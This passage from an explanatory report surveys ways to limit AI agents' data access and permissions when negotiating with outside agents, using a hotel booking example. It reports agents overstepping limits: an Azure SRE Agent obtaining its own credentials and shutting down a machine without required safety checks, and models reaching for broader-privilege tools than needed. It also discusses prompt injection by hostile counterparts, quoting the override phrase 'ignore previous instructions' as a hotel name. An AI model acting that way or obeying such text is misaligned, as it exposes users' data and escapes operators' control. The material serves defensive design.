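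Marro and Torr also mention research systems that simulate outside services so that people can test an agent before it handles real data. A simulated reservation service would have shown that the hotel agent couldn't keep its promise of a 24-hour hold, but only if the simulation's builder had known about the 30-minute limit.

Giving the agent a schema and invented records brings back a small risk of leaks. The agent may repeat parts of the schema to its counterpart, and a travel agent that sees a field called "lowest_rate" learns that a lowest rate exists. If a developer invents a record by copying a real booking and changing only the name, the dates and room number may still identify the guest. The benefit is plausible but has not been measured.

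### Filters that pass only what the task needs

An agent needs some real data to discuss the substance of a booking. *AirGapAgent* (Bagdasarian, Yi and colleagues, 2024) proposed an early way to limit that data. Before the agent talks to an outsider, a separate language model selects the user data that the task requires, and the agent receives only that. On invented user profiles, the design scored about 90% for both usefulness and privacy, while hijacking attacks lowered an ordinary agent's privacy by about 50%.

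This filter either passes an item whole or blocks it. A home address is relevant to choosing a flight, so the agent gets the street and house number even though "the Paris area" would be enough. *Firewalls to Secure Dynamic LLM Agentic Networks*, by a team that includes Bagdasarian, describes a two-filter design meant to fix this.

The first filter sits between the agent and its user's files and makes the data less precise. Its travel rules replace an exact age with "adult" and a budget with a range, and they block passport details. The filter never receives the counterpart's messages, or even the agent's own query, so an attacker can't influence it.

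The other filter handles incoming messages in three steps:

1. A language model converts the counterpart's message into fixed fields, such as property type, star rating and price per night.
2. Ordinary code compares every field with a list of permitted names, types and values, and deletes anything else.
3. The code replaces names with labels, so a hotel called "ignore previous instructions" reaches the agent as "hotel_3".

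A hostile message may fool the model in the first step, but the code in the second step still deletes anything that doesn't fit the format, which has no field for flattery, urgency or commands.

The researchers tested the design on ConVerse, the benchmark in which outside service agents try to extract private details or cause harmful actions. Averaged over travel, property and insurance, the share of privacy attacks that succeeded against GPT-5 fell from 84.7% to 10.2%, and the share of security attacks from 60.4% to 3.4%. The travel results show what each filter contributes:

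| Protection for GPT-5 | Privacy attacks that succeeded | Security attacks that succeeded | Plan completed during privacy tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.5% | 55.3% | 96.6% |
| Data filter only | 29.3% | 30.8% | 98.8% |
| Message filter only | 20.7% | 1.1% | 95.6% |
| Both | 7.8% | 3.3% | 95.6% |

The message filter alone stops nearly all the manipulation, but protecting privacy requires both filters. Agents remained almost as useful with both in place. In the privacy tests, Gemini 2.5 Flash completed 96% of its plans, up from 83% without the filters, and Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 87%, down from 91%, a drop small enough to be due to chance.

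These are the best measured results for any of the compromises, with some reservations. Two of the researchers also helped create ConVerse, so they worked on both the attacks and the defence. In another test, 67.3% of privacy attacks succeeded against an adaptation of AirGapAgent, compared with 5.5% against the two filters. That test used the two invented travellers whose conversations had supplied the filters' rules, which gave the filters an advantage. The advantage was probably slight, because in a separate comparison GPT-5 leaked in 9.1% of attacks on travellers the rules had never covered and 6.4% of attacks on those they had.

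Some attacks still work despite the filters. The data filter sometimes passes too much detail, such as "rock climbing and scuba diving" where "high-risk adventure activities" would be enough, and several vague details together may still identify a person. The message filter can't distinguish a suitable insurance add-on from an unnecessary one, because both are valid entries. It would also accept a false price, such as €30 a night for a five-star hotel in central Paris. Each filter adds one short model call per turn.

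For the Lisbon booking, the filter's main advantage is that the travel company can write its fixed format in advance and use it with every hotel. The hotel agent keeps writing ordinary sentences and the filter translates them, so the two agents don't need to negotiate a format. But the filter is a poor tool for negotiating a new one. If the hotel agent proposed a field for a new city tax, the filter would delete the proposal. The approach also suits travel, where most values come from a known list, better than open-ended work.

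### Cryptography that agents propose themselves

Cryptography can let two parties calculate something from their private data without showing each other that data. With private set intersection, for example, two people can find the dates when both are free without revealing the rest of their calendars. People rarely use such methods in daily life because the mathematics is too hard to do by hand, but an agent with the right software can use them.

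The Lisbon agents could use a related method to check whether the traveller's limit is at least as high as the hotel's minimum. The hotel would learn that a deal is possible, but not that the limit is €180. Both agents could therefore bargain with their real figures, which isolation rules out.

In *Protocol Agent*, De Rossi (2026) tested whether agents can suggest such methods themselves. His benchmark has 50 everyday situations, such as splitting a bill fairly without revealing salaries. The descriptions don't name the technique, so an agent has to recognise which one fits, persuade its counterpart to use it, and carry it out with a calculator for cryptography. A model scored the conversations on five qualities, and De Rossi converted the scores to a scale from 0 to 1.

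Before training, the models did poorly. DeepSeek V3.1 scored 0.47 overall and 0.35 for the security of what it proposed. After training on about 9,300 examples, those scores rose to 0.69 and 0.76. But its score for using the calculator fell from 0.43 to 0.32, so it had become better at describing secure methods than at carrying them out. Qwen3-30B improved from 0.39 to 0.68, but OpenAI's larger gpt-oss-120b barely changed.

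That gap matters because a method that sounds secure can fail to hide anything. Suppose the travel agent sends a hash of its price limit instead of the number. The hotel can hash every whole number from 1 to 1,000, find the match, and learn the limit. De Rossi included mistakes like this in the training examples.

The test assumed that counterparts would mostly follow the agreed procedure, even if they tried to learn more than they should. A dishonest hotel could probe the limit with false minimums, so the travel company would have to allow only one comparison per booking. In the benchmark, each model talked to a copy of itself, and De Rossi tested none of the leading commercial models. Commercial models would probably score higher, but a hotel's agent unfamiliar with the technique might be harder to persuade. For now, having a developer build one well-tested comparison would be safer than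 letting agents invent their own.

### NDAI zones

Another way to let agents use all their data is to make them forget it afterward. An inventor who wants to sell an idea has to describe it, but a buyer who has heard the description no longer needs to pay. An NDAI zone addresses this by running both parties' agents inside a trusted execution environment, which is protected hardware that hides a program's memory from outsiders. If the agents reach a deal, the program releases only the agreement; otherwise it releases nothing and deletes the conversation.

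In such a zone, the Lisbon agents could state the €180 limit and the €150 minimum openly, and only the agreed price would leave. The protection depends on the hardware and the program running there. If the program allowed free text in the agreement, that text could also carry private data out.

An agent can't observe what kind of computer it is running on, so it has to rely on evidence in its prompt or from a tool. The hardware can supply an attestation, a cryptographic proof of which program is running. Bottazzi and Park (2026), in *Security awareness in LLM agents*, tested how ten models respond to this evidence. Each model played an inventor's agent answering a buyer's question, with ten inventions, four situations and five repetitions, for 2,000 runs in total. Another model scored how much of the invention each answer disclosed, from 0 for nothing to 1 for everything:

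| What the inventor's agent knew | Average disclosure |
|---|---|
| It was not in protected hardware | 0.30 |
| The prompt said it was, without proof | 0.45 |
| The prompt said it was, and the check passed | 0.47 |
| The prompt said it was, and the check failed | 0.09 |

All ten models disclosed less after a failed check. Compared with an unproven claim, a passed check raised disclosure in seven models and lowered it in three. Claude Sonnet 4.6's disclosure score rose from 0.24 to 0.64, while GPT-4o's fell by 0.53. On average, the unproven claim raised disclosure far more than the passed check did.

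Bottazzi and Park ran the test on ordinary computers with invented check results, and a model may hold back for reasons unrelated to security. Their findings are still a good reason not to let the model judge whether its surroundings are safe. The harness can instead verify the attestation and load the private data only if the check passes.

This would protect the data, but it might not produce better deals. In an earlier trial with the board game Diplomacy, players who could negotiate in an NDAI zone formed fewer and weaker alliances, although Bottazzi and Park had expected them to form more.

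### Read-only planning modes

Many coding agents already have a read-only mode that lasts until a user approves a plan. In this mode, the agent sees real files, so it would notice the weekly rates and empty fields that a description leaves out.

Google's *Gemini CLI planning tools* describes a plan mode in a coding agent that Google replaced for some users in June 2026. After the user confirms the switch to plan mode, the agent has only read-only tools, though it can write its plan to a file in a designated folder. When the agent asks to leave the mode, the software checks that the file exists and shows the plan to the user. If the user rejects the plan, the agent stays in plan mode and gets the user's comments.

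Shells are hard to restrict because the same tool can list files or delete them. The plan mode in AgentScope, a toolkit for building agents, decides what to allow by the tool's name, so it can't distinguish the two uses and blocks the shell by default. Developers can allow it, since a shell is often the most flexible way to investigate a project. The prompt then includes an instruction to use only commands that read, but nothing enforces this, and AgentScope's guide recommends adding a sandbox. The guide also warns that helper agents started in plan mode don't inherit the restriction, so an agent blocked from deleting files may still be able to delete them through a helper.

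Neither company reports how often these modes prevent harm. The modes also have the same weakness in a negotiation as Codex's read-only profile, because the agent can still pass what it reads to its counterpart.

An owner could avoid this by splitting the work between two agents. One would read the hotel's database in plan mode, with no connection to the travel agent, and write a description that included the weekly rates. The isolated negotiator would receive the description after someone had checked it for personal details. This would give the negotiator most of what it lacks, but it would require another check.

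Agents with read access can also be given a safe place to practise. Snowflake's *Secure AI Agents* describes a setting that gives agents fewer permissions than their users have. In its example, agents can read data across the company's account but write only to a sandbox database, and they can't take on the role that reveals masked personal details. A hotel agent with similar permissions could make a test booking to check whether the system accepts it, without changing a real reservation.

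### Permissions that expire

A permission can also cover a single action. *If you want a secure AI agent, start restricting its environment* (2026) describes how Microsoft rebuilt Azure SRE Agent, which investigates and repairs faults in companies' cloud systems. In earlier versions, the agent had obtained its own login credentials when its existing ones expired, and had shut down a machine although some of the required safety checks were unavailable. Nobody had attacked the agent in either case, and Microsoft concluded that it would eventually do anything its environment allowed.

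The agent now works in a small virtual machine that never contains a real password. When a tool needs to log in, it receives a placeholder, as in Strands Box. Microsoft's placeholders are more restricted, because each works for only one tool call, one destination and one operation, and then expires.

Broader rules let the agent use this access to read without asking, but require a person's approval for every change and forbid deleting anything. According to Microsoft's *Agent permissions in Azure SRE Agent*, an agent with read-only access can ask for temporary extra rights when it has to act. Under Microsoft's *tool access policies*, an administrator can relax a rule for a single conversation, for example to help an engineer during an emergency.

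The Lisbon hotel could use single-use permissions even during coordination. Its harness might allow one query that lists the charging units in the rate table. From the answer, "night, week, person", the agent would learn what the written description left out, but nothing about any guest. The risk grows with each query, because every answer enters the agent's context and could reach the counterpart. The owner should therefore choose the permitted queries before the counterpart can influence the choice.

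Microsoft has published no figures on how many errors or attacks the new design prevents. It is still building parts of the design, including a system that would judge each change by its target and the evidence for it, so that low-risk changes need no approval. Microsoft also says it only recently closed two gaps. An agent could sometimes perform a blocked action through a different tool, and an MCP server could expand what its tools did after someone had approved the server. Recording a hash of the approved tool descriptions would help with the second gap, as it does with protocol documents.

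Similar controls are spreading to other products. *Microsoft wants to limit AI agents' permissions* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that Microsoft's Dynamic Permissions, announced in October, give an agent only the authority an approved task needs, and only while the task needs it. The agent can never have more authority than its user. But it might still read a hostile instruction while its permission is valid.

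### Agents that choose more powerful tools than they need

Temporary permissions work best if agents ask for extra access only when they need it. Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents do this in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*. They wrote 544 simulated tasks in areas such as databases, health care and government. Each task came with three tools that had narrow permissions and three that had broad ones, and any of the six could complete it. They then made the narrow tools fail temporarily, for example with a connection error.

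Six of the eleven models used a broad tool before trying all the narrow ones in more than 30% of tasks. Qwen3-8B, a small model, had the highest rate, at 65%. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%.

Failures made agents more likely to use broad tools. GPT-5.2 started with a broad tool in only 5 tasks, but switched to one in 13 tasks after trying one narrow tool and in 35 after trying two. A brief network fault could therefore lead the hotel agent to request administrator rights it doesn't need, and a tired employee might approve the request.

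Training a model to refuse harmful requests didn't reliably help. It lowered the rate for one model from 69% to 63% but raised it for another from 50% to 61%. An instruction to prefer narrow tools reduced the problem, but less so once tools began to fail. Training aimed at this behaviour worked better, cutting Qwen3-8B's rate to 27% with almost no loss of general ability.

The tools were simulated, and real systems rarely offer six equally good ways to do something. But even 27% is too high for an owner to rely on the model's restraint. The harness should leave broad tools off the list until there is a reason to add them, and it should respond to a connection error by retrying, not by granting more access.

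### Trust tiers and approved protocols

A different approach gives more freedom to material that has proved reliable. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, propose this for skills, which are packaged instructions or code that an agent can reuse. They define four tiers:

1. The agent sees only the skill's name and description.
2. It can read the instructions but can't act on them.
3. It can use the skill, but a person approves each action or a sandbox confines it.
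4. It can use the skill without individual approvals, within fixed permissions and under monitoring.

A skill moves up after it has behaved well several times, and a single safety violation moves it down. The software around the agent has to control these moves, because text in a hostile skill could otherwise persuade the agent to promote that skill.

A protocol document with its routine is much like a skill, so an owner could use the same tiers. A new protocol would start with invented bookings, move on to real bookings that an employee confirms, and finally run unattended. Jiang and colleagues don't test this scheme, and it has a weakness if an owner applies it to counterparts instead of protocols, because a dishonest hotel can behave well until it reaches the top tier. A protocol's author can't do the same if the protocol's text and code can't change.

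Agents that reuse an approved protocol need no coordination phase, so isolating agents during that phase doesn't limit them. Marro and Torr recommend public collections of tested code for common connections between services, with version numbers and records of how each piece was made. Reuse also spreads the cost of checking. If 100 pairs of companies share one $5 review, each pair pays five cents, about the cost of two or three exchanges in ordinary language under the cost model's 2024 figures.

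Some evidence suggests that reviewed material is also better. Jiang and colleagues cite a benchmark in which skills that people had selected and checked raised agents' success rates by an average of 16.2 percentage points, while agents that wrote their own skills did 1.3 points worse on average. This suggests that two agents' first draft of a protocol may not be worth reusing until someone has improved it, although the benchmark tested skills rather than message formats.

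But a shared collection is an attractive target for attackers. Researchers found 1,184 malicious skills in the public registry for OpenClaw, the open-source agent framework, within weeks of its launch. Some had nearly the same names as popular legitimate skills. Owners should therefore treat a shared protocol like a negotiated one and use only the exact version they have approved.

### The dispute over default access

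Marro and Torr oppose confining agents to narrow tasks that need a person's approval before each contact with the outside. In a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, they argue that agents can cheaply connect almost any two digital services by translating between formats and using websites made for people. A small hotel could work with a large booking platform without paying programmers to build the link, and customers could leave a platform without losing their data. Marro and Torr think severe limits would remove the flexibility this requires.

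The position paper proposes limiting agents' access with three protections used together: a signed document that lists what an agent may do, a sandbox, and continuous monitoring. A checker would compare every action with the document, and another system would stop the agent or reverse its actions if something went wrong. The paper acknowledges that the main difficulty is building a checker that is fast and raises few false alarms. It doesn't test the combination.

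Security specialists usually deny access by default and add permissions one by one. In Aryan (2026), *AI agents must be given limited access to network*, Microsoft's Mike Yeh says that agents should by default have only the privileges they need for their task. MeriTalk's *Agencies Urge AI Agent Access Limits, Weigh Human Oversight* (2026) reports similar advice from officials at a conference in Washington. Rudolf Rojas of the US Department of Agriculture said he would not want to give an agent his own privileges. But the officials disagreed about supervision. An adviser at Customs and Border Protection wanted a person involved at all times, while Rojas doubted that agencies had the staff for it.

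The two sides disagree less than they seem to. A signed permission document already blocks whatever it doesn't list, and it could give one set of permissions for coordination and another for execution. Marro and Torr object to constant human approval, but isolating agents during coordination doesn't require it. The remaining dispute is over how to handle needs that nobody foresaw. The AgentDyn results support Marro and Torr on this point, because agents whose tools were fixed in advance completed almost none of the tasks that required a change of plan.

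Refusal is easiest to justify when mistakes are permanent. Software can cancel a wrong reservation, but it can't take back a passport number once a hotel has it. For private data, prevention has to come before monitoring and reversal. For actions that an owner can easily undo, Marro and Torr's approach seems better, because the occasional mistake will often be less of a burden than preventing every one.

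### Official guidance in 2026

Governments have mostly taken the cautious view. On 1 May 2026, CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, announced joint guidance with the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The 30-page guidance contains more than 100 recommendations, according to Mondaq's *Multi Agency Guidance On Securing Agentic AI Systems*. The agencies advise against giving agents broad access to sensitive data or critical systems. Biometric Update's *Cybersecurity agencies issue new guidance for adopting agentic AI* reports that they also tell organisations to start with low-risk tasks and to put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment" ahead of efficiency.

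The British agency's shorter version comes closest to the idea of separate phases. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*, the guidance recommends limiting what agents can access, what they can do and when. It also advises using temporary credentials and revoking extra access as soon as a task ends.

In October, US agencies released two more documents. The first covers incidents during the training and evaluation of agents. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* lists minimal access, single-use infrastructure and strict lists of permitted network addresses among the document's practices. The agencies tell organisations to expect agents to frequently find and exploit mistakes in these controls. The second document, from the standards institute NIST, sets out ten principles for agents' identities and permissions. Biometric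 Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* (2026) summarises them as keeping access "minimal, temporary and revocable", and notes that technology doesn't yet satisfy all ten.

This advice is about access in general, so an owner has to work out how it applies to two agents negotiating a format. Withholding the hotel's database until the agents need it is a straightforward application. The guidance is less helpful on the harder question of how much delay and lost business to accept for this precaution.

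### Matching isolation to risk and reuse

The best way to restrict access depends mainly on how much harm a mistake could do and how often the agents will use the agreement. The table below combines evidence on security, performance and cost, but it is not a published standard, and nobody has tested it as a whole. "Many exchanges" means enough to recover the cost of the checks. In the cost model, that is about 250 exchanges for one human review, and far fewer if several companies share the review.

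| Possible harm | A few exchanges | Many exchanges |
|---|---|---|
| Slight: public data and no write permission, as in a weather forecast | Talk in ordinary language, with access to the public data only | Negotiate a format without private data, and rely on automated checks |
| Moderate: one customer's data and a small payment, as in the Lisbon booking | Use an approved protocol. If none exists, talk through filters and issue a single-use permission for the booking | Isolate both agents, give them schemas and invented records, run the automated checks, and share one human review |
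| Severe or permanent: medical records, large payments or control of critical systems | Use an approved protocol or hand the task to a person | Isolate both agents, have each company review the agreement, start fresh agents, and require a person's approval for anything irreversible |
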